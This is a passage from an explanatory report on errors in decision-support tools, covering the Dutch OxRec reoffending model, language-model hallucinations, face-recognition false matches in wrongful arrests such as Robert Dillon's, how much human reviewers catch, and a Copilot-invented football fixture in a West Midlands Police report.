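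Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, see this as a common problem in criminal justice. The outcomes in the data often fail to match what judges care about, and the data omit much of what judges know. Ludwig and Mullainathan blame the people who build and deploy the algorithms, and reject the idea that machine learning is bound to fail in this field. Their argument applies to most of OxRec's model errors, because people chose the training data, the definitions and which variables to leave out, and could have chosen differently. It applies less well to the errors that remain when a calibrated model has used all the information it has.

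### Why recalibration is not retraining

The adjustment to Dutch reoffending rates was a recalibration. In general form, the Dutch formulas are:

risk = 1 − S^exp(c × z)

The researchers estimated S and c from Dutch data, but kept the Swedish parameters that make up z.

This corrected the average, but it could not improve the ranking within either group. Because c is positive and the same for everyone in the group, a person with a higher z always has a higher risk, whatever the values of S and c. If the model ranks a harmless volunteer above a man who will reoffend, it still does so after recalibration. The AUC stays exactly the same. (For the same reason, an AUC test within each group would hardly have reacted to the swapped formulas.)

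Retraining would have estimated the parameters again, which matters particularly when a variable is removed, because training sets all the parameters together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drug misuse adds 0.5 to the risk score and unemployment adds 0.3, and that 60% of unemployed people misuse drugs but only 20% of employed people do. The average scores of the two groups then differ by 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.5. If a programmer deletes the drug question without changing the other parameters, the difference shrinks to 0.3 and the model underestimates the risk of unemployed people relative to employed people. Retraining without the drug question would raise the unemployment parameter to about 0.5, because it would then also account for the higher rate of drug misuse among unemployed people.

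Fazel and colleagues planned retraining as a last step but skipped it because recalibration gave adequate results and they wanted to test the existing tool, not build a new one. They also justified setting a missing variable to a constant by arguing that this shifts every score equally, so a new value of S absorbs the effect. That works for the group average but does not help a person with psychosis, whose score should have differed from the others.

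The Inspectorate thinks the services should have had the model retrained, either during the validation or later with their own data. In NL Times, Fazel called it incorrect to say that OxRec "relies" on older Swedish data, because his team had revised and adapted the model for Dutch use and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. The two sides are describing different parts of the formula, since the overall level of the percentages is based on Dutch data but the weight of each answer still comes from Swedish data. The lower AUC is a reason to try retraining, but it does not prove that Dutch parameters would rank people better, and no comparison has been published.

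The Inspectorate objected to the neighbourhood score and income as possible sources of discrimination. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), a set of written answers to parliament, State Secretary Van Bruggen agreed that ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic. The services will remove another variable only if it leads to an unjustified distinction between people. If they do, they will need to retrain the model to avoid adding a new error.

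### Choosing a threshold

The threshold determines whether misses (people below it who reoffend) or false alarms (people above it who do not) are more common.

The Dutch validation reports how often OxRec was right about prisoners at each threshold for general reoffending. The table converts those rates into numbers for 1,000 prisoners, of whom 440 reoffend within two years.

| Who counts as an alarm | Misses | False alarms | All mistakes |
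|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 560 | 560 |
| Risk above 30% (medium or high) | 44 | 386 | 430 |
| Risk above 50% (high) | 220 | 146 | 366 |
| Nobody | 440 | 0 | 440 |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% catches 176 more reoffenders and adds 240 false alarms. Reducing both missed reoffenders and false alarms requires a model that ranks people better, because changing the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other. As the last row shows, the 50% threshold produces only 74 fewer mistakes per 1,000 prisoners than a rule that never raises an alarm.

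Counting all mistakes equally is itself a choice. Let a false alarm cost F and a miss cost M, in whatever units a society uses for unnecessary restrictions and for new victims. Raising an alarm about a person with risk p costs (1 − p) × F on average, and not raising one costs p × M. The alarm is the better option when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the right threshold is 50%. A threshold of 30% makes sense if a miss is about 2.3 times as bad.

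The developers of OxRec chose Dutch thresholds that put roughly the same share of people in each category as the original model had, rounded to the nearest 10%, rather than weighing harms in this way. Their method is a reasonable way to describe relative risk, but it gives a court no reason to treat a person at 51% differently from one at 49%.

### False statements by language models

A language model, which generates text, can also give wrong answers when its code is correct. Researchers often call such a model's plausible false statements "hallucinations." In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

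Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate the statistics of a large collection of text. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible text. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. They then imagine a test of telling the two apart, in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random.

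Any base model can take this test. It accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of test items it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"), and err is the share of false texts it produces when it generates freely, then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text that has a probability above 1/|E| and the share of the model's own output that does. If the model gets 10% of the test wrong, |V|/|E| is 1%, and δ is 2%, then at least 17% of the model's output is false.

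The factor of 2 arises in both ways the model can fail the test. If the model accepts an error, it must have given that text a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates the text at least twice as often as the test contains it. If the model rejects valid texts that make up a share m of the training data, those texts make up m/2 of the test. A calibrated model produces low-probability texts about a share m of the time. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output here, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the low-probability texts must be errors.

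Birthdays are a good example because no pattern links a name to a date. A model that has not seen a person's birthday cannot work it out, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Kalai and colleagues show that, for arbitrary facts like these, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, which lower the 20% to about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples.

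The result assumes that the training text contains no errors. This is unrealistic but favours the model, since false training text would probably add more mistakes. The result also requires far more possible errors than valid answers, because otherwise |V|/|E| becomes so large that the bound is of little use. Finally, δ must be small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it usually is after the first stage of training, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by scaling its probabilities up or down. Published measurements of GPT-4 support this, as the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and less so afterwards.

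Calibration is desirable in OxRec, which reports a 36% risk as 36%, but it leads to false statements in a base model. A base model with the same uncertainty about a date writes one date without showing the reader its probability.

Some systems can therefore avoid false statements. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes any. The bound permits this because the program's output does not resemble the training text, so δ is large.

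One objection concerns the meaning of "valid". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* builds on earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that this earlier framework defines truth only by the source documents. If a model learned from Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even a correct proof of a new theorem.

The 2025 version largely avoids the problem, since V can include true statements that the training data lack. Someone still has to decide which texts belong in V. This is easy for birthdays, but people may disagree about a summary of a novel or a piece of legal advice, and the theorem does not help them decide. Such requests can also have a very large number of valid answers, which weakens the bound.

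Several of OxRec's other problems have counterparts in language models. Kalai and colleagues mention that models can repeat false statements from their training text. They also mention distribution shift, as when some models wrongly answer an unusual question about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead. A model can also be badly suited to its task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts reliably.

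Later training could teach models to admit uncertainty, but the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer also scores zero, so a guess can only raise the score. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one gains 1, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

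This is the same calculation as for OxRec's threshold, except that a wrong answer replaces a false alarm and a missed point replaces a missed reoffender. Kalai and colleagues would ideally base the penalty on the harm a wrong answer does, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users. They suggest that test designers instead state a value of t in the instructions, even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

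## How does a false face match become an arrest?

Police use face recognition to identify people in photographs. A program compares the picture with a large collection of images, such as mugshots and driver's licence photos, and returns the most similar ones. A false match is a result that links the picture to the wrong person.

In August 2024, a false match led a sheriff's deputy to arrest Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. He was charged with luring or enticing a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Prosecutors dropped the charge two months later, and in June 2026 he sued the police. Most of the details are one side's allegations, taken from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, filed on his behalf.

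### From a photograph to a list of candidates

The picture of the unknown person is called the probe, and the collection of known faces is the gallery. Software finds the face in the probe, may resize or enhance it, and passes it to a neural network. The network turns the face into a list of numbers called a template.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that such a network learns from pairs of pictures. For each pair, the training program adjusts the network's parameters, usually tens of millions of them, to raise the similarity score if both pictures show the same person and lower it if they show different people. After enough pairs, the network can also compare people who were not in the training data.

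Systems compute the similarity score in different ways. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between two templates a and b:

s = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If templates had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Identical templates score 1. Real templates are much longer, but the calculation is the same.

The program scores every face in the gallery against the probe and sorts the results. Some systems then return only the faces that score above a threshold, if any. Investigators often work without a threshold and get the highest-scoring faces, however low the scores are. The *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls a search with the threshold at zero "investigation" and one with a higher threshold "identification".

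An investigative search always returns a candidate, because some face in the gallery always scores highest. If the culprit is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, even when the code and the network work well, because the program's task is to find similar faces. The mistake comes when somebody assumes that the most similar face is the culprit's.

### What "93 percent" measures

The police file on Dillon records "a 93% match on facial features". This is a similarity score, which measures how close two templates are, but it is easy to misread as a 93% chance that he was the man in the picture.

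The designers of a system also choose the scale for its similarity scores. According to the ACLU, some programs show a percentage and others a number between zero and 1,000. A program that computes a cosine of 0.86 for two faces could display it as 86%. It could also convert the cosine's range of −1 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 100 and display the same result as 93%. NIST warns that scores from different algorithms are not comparable.

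A score alone cannot be a calibrated probability that a candidate is the right person, because that probability also depends on the gallery. NIST notes that larger galleries tend to produce higher scores for wrong people because they contain more similar faces. A score of 93 is therefore weaker evidence after a search of millions of faces than after a search of a few hundred.

The ACLU tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition product, at its default threshold of 80%, and the program matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Amazon objected that its documentation recommended a threshold of 99% for police work. That criticism is fair, but a police force that kept the default setting would have had the same problem.

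### How many strangers will match?

Suppose a program has a threshold at which it wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. That sounds safe. But if police search a gallery of ten million faces, the expected number of false candidates is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

The calculation assumes that every comparison with a stranger carries the same small risk of a false match. A brother or a lookalike is much more likely to be falsely matched than most people, but the average is still ten.

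The search can add at most one true candidate, if each person appears in the gallery once. Let p be the chance that the culprit is in the gallery, and suppose the program finds a culprit who is there 90% of the time. Over many searches, the share of candidates who are the right person is then

0.9p / (0.9p + expected false candidates)

The table gives this share for the threshold above and for a much stricter one, with one false match per 100 million comparisons. (A stricter threshold would also miss more culprits. The table ignores this and keeps the 90%.)

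| Chance that the culprit is in the gallery | 10 false candidates expected | 0.1 false candidates expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.3% | 90% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 82% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 47% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

If only one culprit in ten is in the gallery, more than half of the candidates are wrong even with the stricter threshold. The investigator usually can't tell which row applies, because the search result looks much the same whether or not the culprit is in the gallery. A local man with a driver's licence is probably in a state's gallery, but a visitor from another state may not be.

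Live face recognition multiplies the comparisons again, because cameras check every passer-by against a watch list. With 100,000 passers-by and 10,000 people on the list, the system makes a billion comparisons. One false match per million comparisons would mean 1,000 false alerts, so a usable live system needs a far stricter threshold. The Federation of American Scientists cites a report by London's Metropolitan Police of 100 arrests made with the help of face recognition and mounted cameras. The arrests show that such systems can find wanted people, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of faces scanned and the number of false alerts.

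### Test photographs and surveillance images

Companies voluntarily submit algorithms to NIST, which tests them on photographs the companies have not seen. The Federation of American Scientists summarises the results for the best performers. A miss means the program fails to match two pictures of the same person.

| Test | False matches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two high-quality frontal photos, January 2025 | 1 in 33,000 comparisons | about 1 in 800 |
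| Mugshot against 1.6 million mugshots, 2025 | 1 in 300 searches | 1 in 2,000 |
| Two mugshots, March 2026 | 1 in 1,000,000 comparisons | 1 in 500 |

The false match rate in the middle row is far lower than the one in a million used in the example. One false match in about 300 searches of 1.6 million faces is roughly one in 500 million comparisons. If that rate held for ten million faces, about one search in 50 would produce a false candidate. With good photographs and a strict threshold, a modern algorithm can therefore search a very large gallery and rarely match the wrong person.

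Investigators seldom have such photographs. The Federation of American Scientists reports about one miss in 30 when a kiosk camera image is searched against a gallery of visa photos, compared with one in 500 under better conditions. It calls this roughly 18-fold increase fairly typical. Surveillance images are even harder to match because the person may be far away, in shadow or looking elsewhere. The organisation says errors in searches with poor images may be many orders of magnitude more frequent than in a controlled one-to-one comparison. It gives no exact figure and notes that a representative sample of such images is difficult to collect.

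The kiosk figure counts misses, which can harm innocent people when a search has no threshold. If a blurred probe gives the culprit a low score, the culprit drops down the list and a stranger takes first place.

A vendor's ranking is of limited use in judging a police search. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most scenarios of NIST's latest identification test, including every type of mugshot search. The company's algorithms run the Florida system that the Jacksonville sheriff's office uses, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. But the search that matched Dillon took place in 2023, possibly with an older algorithm, and the probe image was nothing like a mugshot.

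### Differences between demographic groups

NIST also compares error rates by sex, age and country of origin, which it uses as a rough substitute for race. False match rates vary far more between groups than miss rates, which differ little. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in March 2025, the best-performing system had a false match rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Among the ten best systems, the average rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35.

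The most extreme comparison is the least certain, because there are fewer photographs of narrowly defined groups, cameras and lighting differ between countries, and a visa photo filed under the wrong name can count as a false match. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice the difference between racial groups is a factor of about 1.5, but this figure is unpublished and he has a commercial interest. Biometric Update also writes that the top-ranked algorithms show very low differences in the latest benchmarks. That is hard to reconcile with an average factor of 23 among the top ten, unless Biometric Update is referring to newer or different algorithms.

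All of these tests use fairly good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists sees some evidence that the differences grow as images get worse, but nobody has measured this well for surveillance footage.

Most people known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face search in the United States are Black. Unequal error rates may be part of the reason. The gallery matters too. If police have arrested Black people disproportionately often, a mugshot gallery contains more Black faces that can produce a false match. Dillon, however, is white, and a poor image can cause a false match for anyone.

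### The search for the man at McDonald's

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, police went to the Jacksonville Beach restaurant, where a girl under twelve told them that a man had repeatedly asked her to leave with him. The next morning an officer watched the surveillance footage and attached two phone photographs to his report. The ACLU believes that he had photographed the computer screen and that these photographs were later used for the face recognition search instead of copies of the video. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera, and photographing a screen adds glare and loses detail.

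The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, spoke to the restaurant manager, who had been on duty that night. She had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she had seen him several times before and called him a "regular customer". O'Connell sent pictures of the man to other agencies. On 15 December, Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied with the 93% match to Dillon. O'Connell apparently did not ask how many candidates the program had returned, how they had scored or how poor the image was, and according to the complaint, Walters did not tell him.

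It is not clear which program Walters used. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the first version of the lawsuit, also named as a defendant the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs FACES, a face recognition system that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas sheriff among defendants in lawsuit over wrongful AI identification* reported that, according to the lawsuit, the search went through FACES. The amended version drops the sheriff as a defendant, and its account of the search mentions only "an FRT [facial recognition technology] database".

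O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon recalls telling him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Dillon says O'Connell answered that he was convinced he had the right man. The ACLU says the investigation file contains no record of the call.

In January 2024, O'Connell asked for licence plate reader data on Dillon's two vehicles for the day of the incident and the days before and after it. An analyst found no sightings in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach. This is weak evidence of innocence by itself, because readers do not cover every road and a suspect can travel in someone else's car. The manager's description of the suspect as a regular is stronger evidence, because a man who lives more than 300 miles from the restaurant is unlikely to be one.

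On 10 January, another officer showed the manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. She chose Dillon's and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". The police never showed the pictures to the girl. The ACLU believes they also never asked McDonald's for its mobile order records, although the man had collected food without ordering at the counter. If he had used the app, his account might have contained a phone number or payment details.

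The case file has no entries from 19 January until 31 July, when O'Connell requested an arrest warrant. His application cited the 93% match and the manager's choice. According to the ACLU, it left out the plate search, the phone call, the quality of the image, the distance to Dillon's home and the words "regular customer". A judge signed the warrant the next day.

A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026) describes body-camera video in which the deputy tells him what Jacksonville Beach police suspect him of. Dillon spent the night in jail and borrowed against the title to his truck to pay his bond. The state attorney's office dropped all charges on 24 October. Biometric Update, citing Gulf Coast News, reports that prosecutors cleared him after he sent them text messages showing that he had worked as usual on the day of the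 crime.

The agencies blame one another. The Jacksonville Beach police said that they submit all warrant requests to the state attorney's office and that whether that office goes ahead is "solely their decision". The city said it does not comment on pending litigation, according to an article carried by News From The States. Sheriff T.K. Waters, whose office had run the search, had said of any officer who offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". After Dillon sued, the Pinellas sheriff's office said that results are "never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to find probable cause from a result alone.

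That last criticism leaves out O'Connell's second piece of evidence, which seemed strong. The manager had seen the man several times and was certain.

### Why the line-up repeated the mistake

In a photo line-up, police place the suspect's picture among pictures of fillers, people they know to be innocent. The line-up tests the suspicion because a witness who is guessing will usually pick a filler. With six photographs, a guessing witness will pick the suspect one time in six.

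A photo lineup works if police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to appearance, such as a fingerprint or a payment record. An innocent suspect then has no particular reason to look like the culprit. A face search removes that protection because it selects people who resemble the culprit. The ACLU adds that police choose fillers who resemble the suspect, so the fillers are likely to look less like the culprit than the suspect does. The witness then picks whichever of the six faces is closest to their memory of the culprit, much as the program did with the culprit's image.

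A hypothetical example shows how much weaker a witness's identification is as evidence when the suspect is a lookalike found by a face search. Suppose police hold 110 line-ups, and the suspect is the culprit in 10 of them. Witnesses recognise a real culprit 80% of the time, so they correctly pick 8. If the 100 innocent suspects look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, witnesses might pick 10 of them. Of the 18 suspects picked, 8 are guilty, or 44%. If the innocent suspects are lookalikes from a face search, witnesses might pick 60 of them. Then only 8 of the 68 suspects picked are guilty, or 12%. The chance of guilt was 9% before any line-up, so being picked in the second case adds very little evidence of guilt, even though witnesses recognise real culprits equally well in both cases.

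A line-up after a face search can still be of some use, because a witness may remember something the probe image did not show, such as a scar, and reject the lookalike. The manager in Jacksonville Beach claimed to know the culprit by sight, which should have helped, but more than two months had passed since that night.

Yu and Wessler, who work on surveillance at the ACLU, attribute at least seven of the 14 wrongful arrests known by April 2026 to line-ups of this kind. In other cases, a police officer compared the two faces, and the same objection applies. These counts do not measure how often witnesses reject a lookalike, because an investigation that ends there does not lead to a wrongful arrest.

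Independent evidence has to come from something other than the face, such as a phone's location or proof of where the suspect was that day. Detroit agreed to a rule like this when it settled with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020. Its officers may no longer request a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law.

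### Lipps, Osorio and Williams

In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained. The Federation of American Scientists describes what appears to be her case, without giving a name. In its account, police accused a grandmother of bank fraud in a state she had never visited, and she was arrested while babysitting four children. She spent nearly six months in jail and, unable to pay her bills, lost her home. As with Dillon, checking her whereabouts could have raised doubts before the arrest.

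In a Kentucky case over a fraudulent cheque, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio accuses the detective, Ryan Kilmer of the Florence police, of relying solely on face recognition, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. According to the complaint, Florence's written policy, like Jacksonville Beach's, treats a face match only as a lead. In November 2026, a federal judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit to go ahead.

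In another case, described by Yu and Wessler, the fact that a name came from a face search was lost as information passed between agencies. An investigator at a bank's headquarters sent a picture of a suspect in a series of Maryland frauds to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition software. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation, so an uncertain search result began to look like a confirmed identification. Williams spent six months in jail.

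### The case for using matches as leads

Police forces argue that a match is only a tip, to be treated like an anonymous phone call. A tip can be wrong nine times out of ten and still be useful if it is easy to check and police check it before arresting anyone. Narrowing a gallery of ten million people to a list of eleven that includes the culprit is a great improvement.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, face recognition led to 2,878 arrests by New York police in their first five years of using it, and police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. It is much harder to say how many of those cases police would have solved anyway. An arrest also doesn't prove that the match was right, as Dillon's case shows.

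By comparison, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counts 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States. Dividing 15 by the number of arrests would make the technology look safer than it is, because the count includes only cases that became public, and someone who never learns that a face search led to their arrest cannot report it. Yu and Wessler say the Maryland police concealed their use of face recognition from the court that issued the warrants for Williams. The count can also lag by years. Maryland's 2021 mistake became public in April 2026.

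The comparison with a tip also depends on what officers do next. The Jacksonville Beach police already had a written order under which results were "strictly investigative leads" and officers had to make their own identity determination. The ACLU argues that the order did not specify what would count as one, so an officer could think a line-up was enough. That reading is plausible because, after getting the match, O'Connell requested plate data, phoned the suspect and arranged a line-up. By the ACLU's account, he then gave the judge the result that agreed with the match and left out the ones that did not.

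## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Organisations that use risk scores, face searches or text generators usually promise that the software only advises and that a person decides. The Jacksonville Beach police had a rule like this, and so did the Dutch probation services. Such a rule works only if reviewers can tell a wrong answer from a right one and are free to disagree with the software. To recognise errors, they need information that did not come from the software, some idea of where it is weak, and time to check.

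A reviewer can also make things worse by overruling a correct answer. Let q be the share of cases in which the tool is right, k the share of its right answers that the reviewer keeps, and c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. The share of right decisions is then

q × k + (1 − q) × c

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a tool's mistakes and overrules 3% of its right answers. If the tool is right 70% of the time, review raises accuracy to 82.9%. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to 94.65%. The value of human review therefore depends on both the tool and the reviewer, and organisations rarely know what share of mistakes their reviewers correct or what share of right answers they overrule.

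### How probation workers used OxRec

Before running OxRec, probation workers gathered their own information about a person's offences, housing, work, finances, relationships, addiction and attitude. But the software showed them the OxRec percentage and category immediately before asking for their final judgement. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

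The training material told workers that they could depart from the result and that the tool did not replace their judgement. However, an internal training podcast told them that their judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. If OxRec gave a low risk and a worker thought the risk was medium, the podcast advised the worker to check whether the percentage was one or two points short of medium, and to adjust their judgement accordingly. In the Inspectorate's simulation, the percentages for general reoffending were wrong by about 5 points on average, so a gap of one or two points meant very little.

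Workers also knew little about the tool's weaknesses. The software did not show how much each answer added to the score, although the published parameters would have made this possible. A worker who knew that the Dutch version ignores severe mental illness could have allowed for it when assessing a person with psychosis. The Inspectorate concluded that the services had not explained OxRec well enough for workers to recognise such cases.

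The Inspectorate interviewed five workers. They said that OxRec counted as much as their own estimate, that it saved them some thinking and justification, and that it could be the deciding factor in doubtful cases. Some added that they still had to justify their conclusion in full and could certainly depart from the tool's estimate. Five interviews are too few to show how common either view was among the staff.

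### What 78% agreement can mean

In 2023 and 2024, workers' final judgements matched OxRec's result in 78% of cases. For the three sex-offence tools, the figure was 82.1%. Workers would often agree with the formula even if they judged cases independently, because both consider past offences, drug use and employment, and there are only three categories to choose from, so these figures don't show that staff mostly followed the software.

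Suppose a share a of workers' initial judgements already match the tool, and workers switch to the tool's answer in a share s of the remaining cases. If nobody switches away from it, the final agreement is

a + (1 − a) × s

If staff would agree with OxRec in 78% of cases on their own and never defer to it, the final agreement is 78%. If they would agree in only 40% of cases, they must give up their own view in 63% of disagreements to reach the same figure. The Inspectorate acknowledged that it could not tell what staff would have concluded without OxRec.

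Researchers at the VU, a university in Amsterdam, tried to measure workers' deference to the OxRec score with a statistical analysis. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, they found that the score and the offence history had the most influence on workers' final judgements. For violent reoffending, the score was the strongest factor, though they did not consider it decisive. Their analysis cannot fully separate deference from agreement, because the score reflects much of the information a worker would consider anyway. To measure deference, the services could have asked workers to record a judgement before and after seeing the score, or given two groups of workers the same fictional cases with different scores.

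The repair of the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 allows a better test because it changed the percentages for reasons unrelated to the people assessed. If workers' judgements of similar people shifted at the same time, workers had been following the tool. The months after the suspension in February 2026, when workers had no score, allow a similar comparison.

Counting the disagreements across all the files might have exposed the swap much earlier. With 43,500 assessments a year, 22% is about 9,600 cases in which a worker disagreed with OxRec. If the workers' judgement was sound, they should have corrected upwards more often for people with long detentions, whose results were too low, and downwards more often for people who were not detained. Each worker would have seen only a few unremarkable disagreements, and the services did no periodic validation in which somebody might have counted them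 all.

### Checking faces that a computer has chosen

In an experiment, researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how well people review a computer's suggestions. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used real Australian passport photographs. Face recognition software searched a database of more than a million images and returned the eight faces most similar to each applicant's. In half the trials, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the matching face or say there was none.

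| Group | Number of people | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Answering "none" every time would have scored 50% without finding a single match. The review staff used this kind of software in their daily work and did no better than untrained people. Years of service made no difference, although individual passport officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%. The specialists did better mainly because they picked the wrong face less often. When the right face was in the list, they overlooked it as often as everyone else.

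White and colleagues partly blame the difficulty on the lookalikes that a search of a huge database finds. The photographs of adults were also taken almost ten years apart on average. But the task is hard even without a database. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs.

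These studies measure skill but do not show whether the software's output sways people. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested this with 149 people recruited online. Each participant compared a surveillance image with three presumably innocent candidates, to whom the researchers had randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the face marked 98 as more similar to the culprit (4.21) than the one marked 84 (3.20). Yet when they had to name the culprit, they chose the three about equally often.

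In another task, the researchers replaced the scores with random biographical details. Of the participants who named somebody, 51.2% chose the man said to have convictions for similar crimes, and only 22.6% chose the one said to have served in the Coast Guard. The biographical details thus influenced whom participants accused, while the scores influenced only how similar the faces seemed. The two tasks are hard to compare, because all the faces in the first were white and all those in the second were Black. Most participants also did badly on an attention check, which may have weakened both effects. The most worrying result for police work may be that 74% of participants in the first task accused somebody, although the right answer was "none of them".

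Other experiments showed people pairs of faces with a label giving a computer's verdict on whether they matched. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports that when the label gave no verdict, participants correctly judged about 74% to 88% of matching pairs and 40% to 69% of non-matching ones. They were generally less accurate when the label was wrong than when it gave no verdict.

People also reject good advice. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), participants saw the answers of a system that was right about every pair in the test. Every participant still got at least one pair wrong, so each must have rejected at least one correct answer. They also had little insight into how well they were doing. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical is unlikely to be enough, because they would then reject more right answers as well as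 more wrong ones.

### A football match that never took place

A false sentence in a report can be much easier to check than a face, but somebody still has to check it. In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised on a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, due in Birmingham on 6 November. On 16 October, the city council's Safety Advisory Group, which includes the police and other organisations, decided that Maccabi's supporters should not attend. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, and the police told it in a written report that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

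The two clubs had never played this match. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the home secretary, chief inspector of constabulary Cooke (2026) writes that a member of the force traced the sentence to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The false sentence was probably a model error.

Checking a fixture list would have exposed the mistake, yet it remained in a report that a senior officer prepared and the force's most senior level approved. Cooke found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had not helped prepare the report. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of the British parliament, adds that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first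 disclose it to the chief constable. Human review, the usual safeguard, depends on reviewers knowing which parts of a document came from software, but the senior reviewers here apparently did not know that the report contained any AI output.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee on 1 December that the error came from "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026 he blamed a Google search and said the force did not use AI. Six days later he corrected himself in a letter. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it but criticised him for not investigating after it first asked questions.

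The invented match did not cause the original ban, because it first appeared in the report of 24 October. The role of other AI-generated claims is less clear. On 10 October, a commander sent the advisory group's chair a letter about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the letter's questionable claims came from an AI search. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the inaccuracies in their oral briefing on 16 October, but he assumed that the commanders had them in mind when they made their recommendation.

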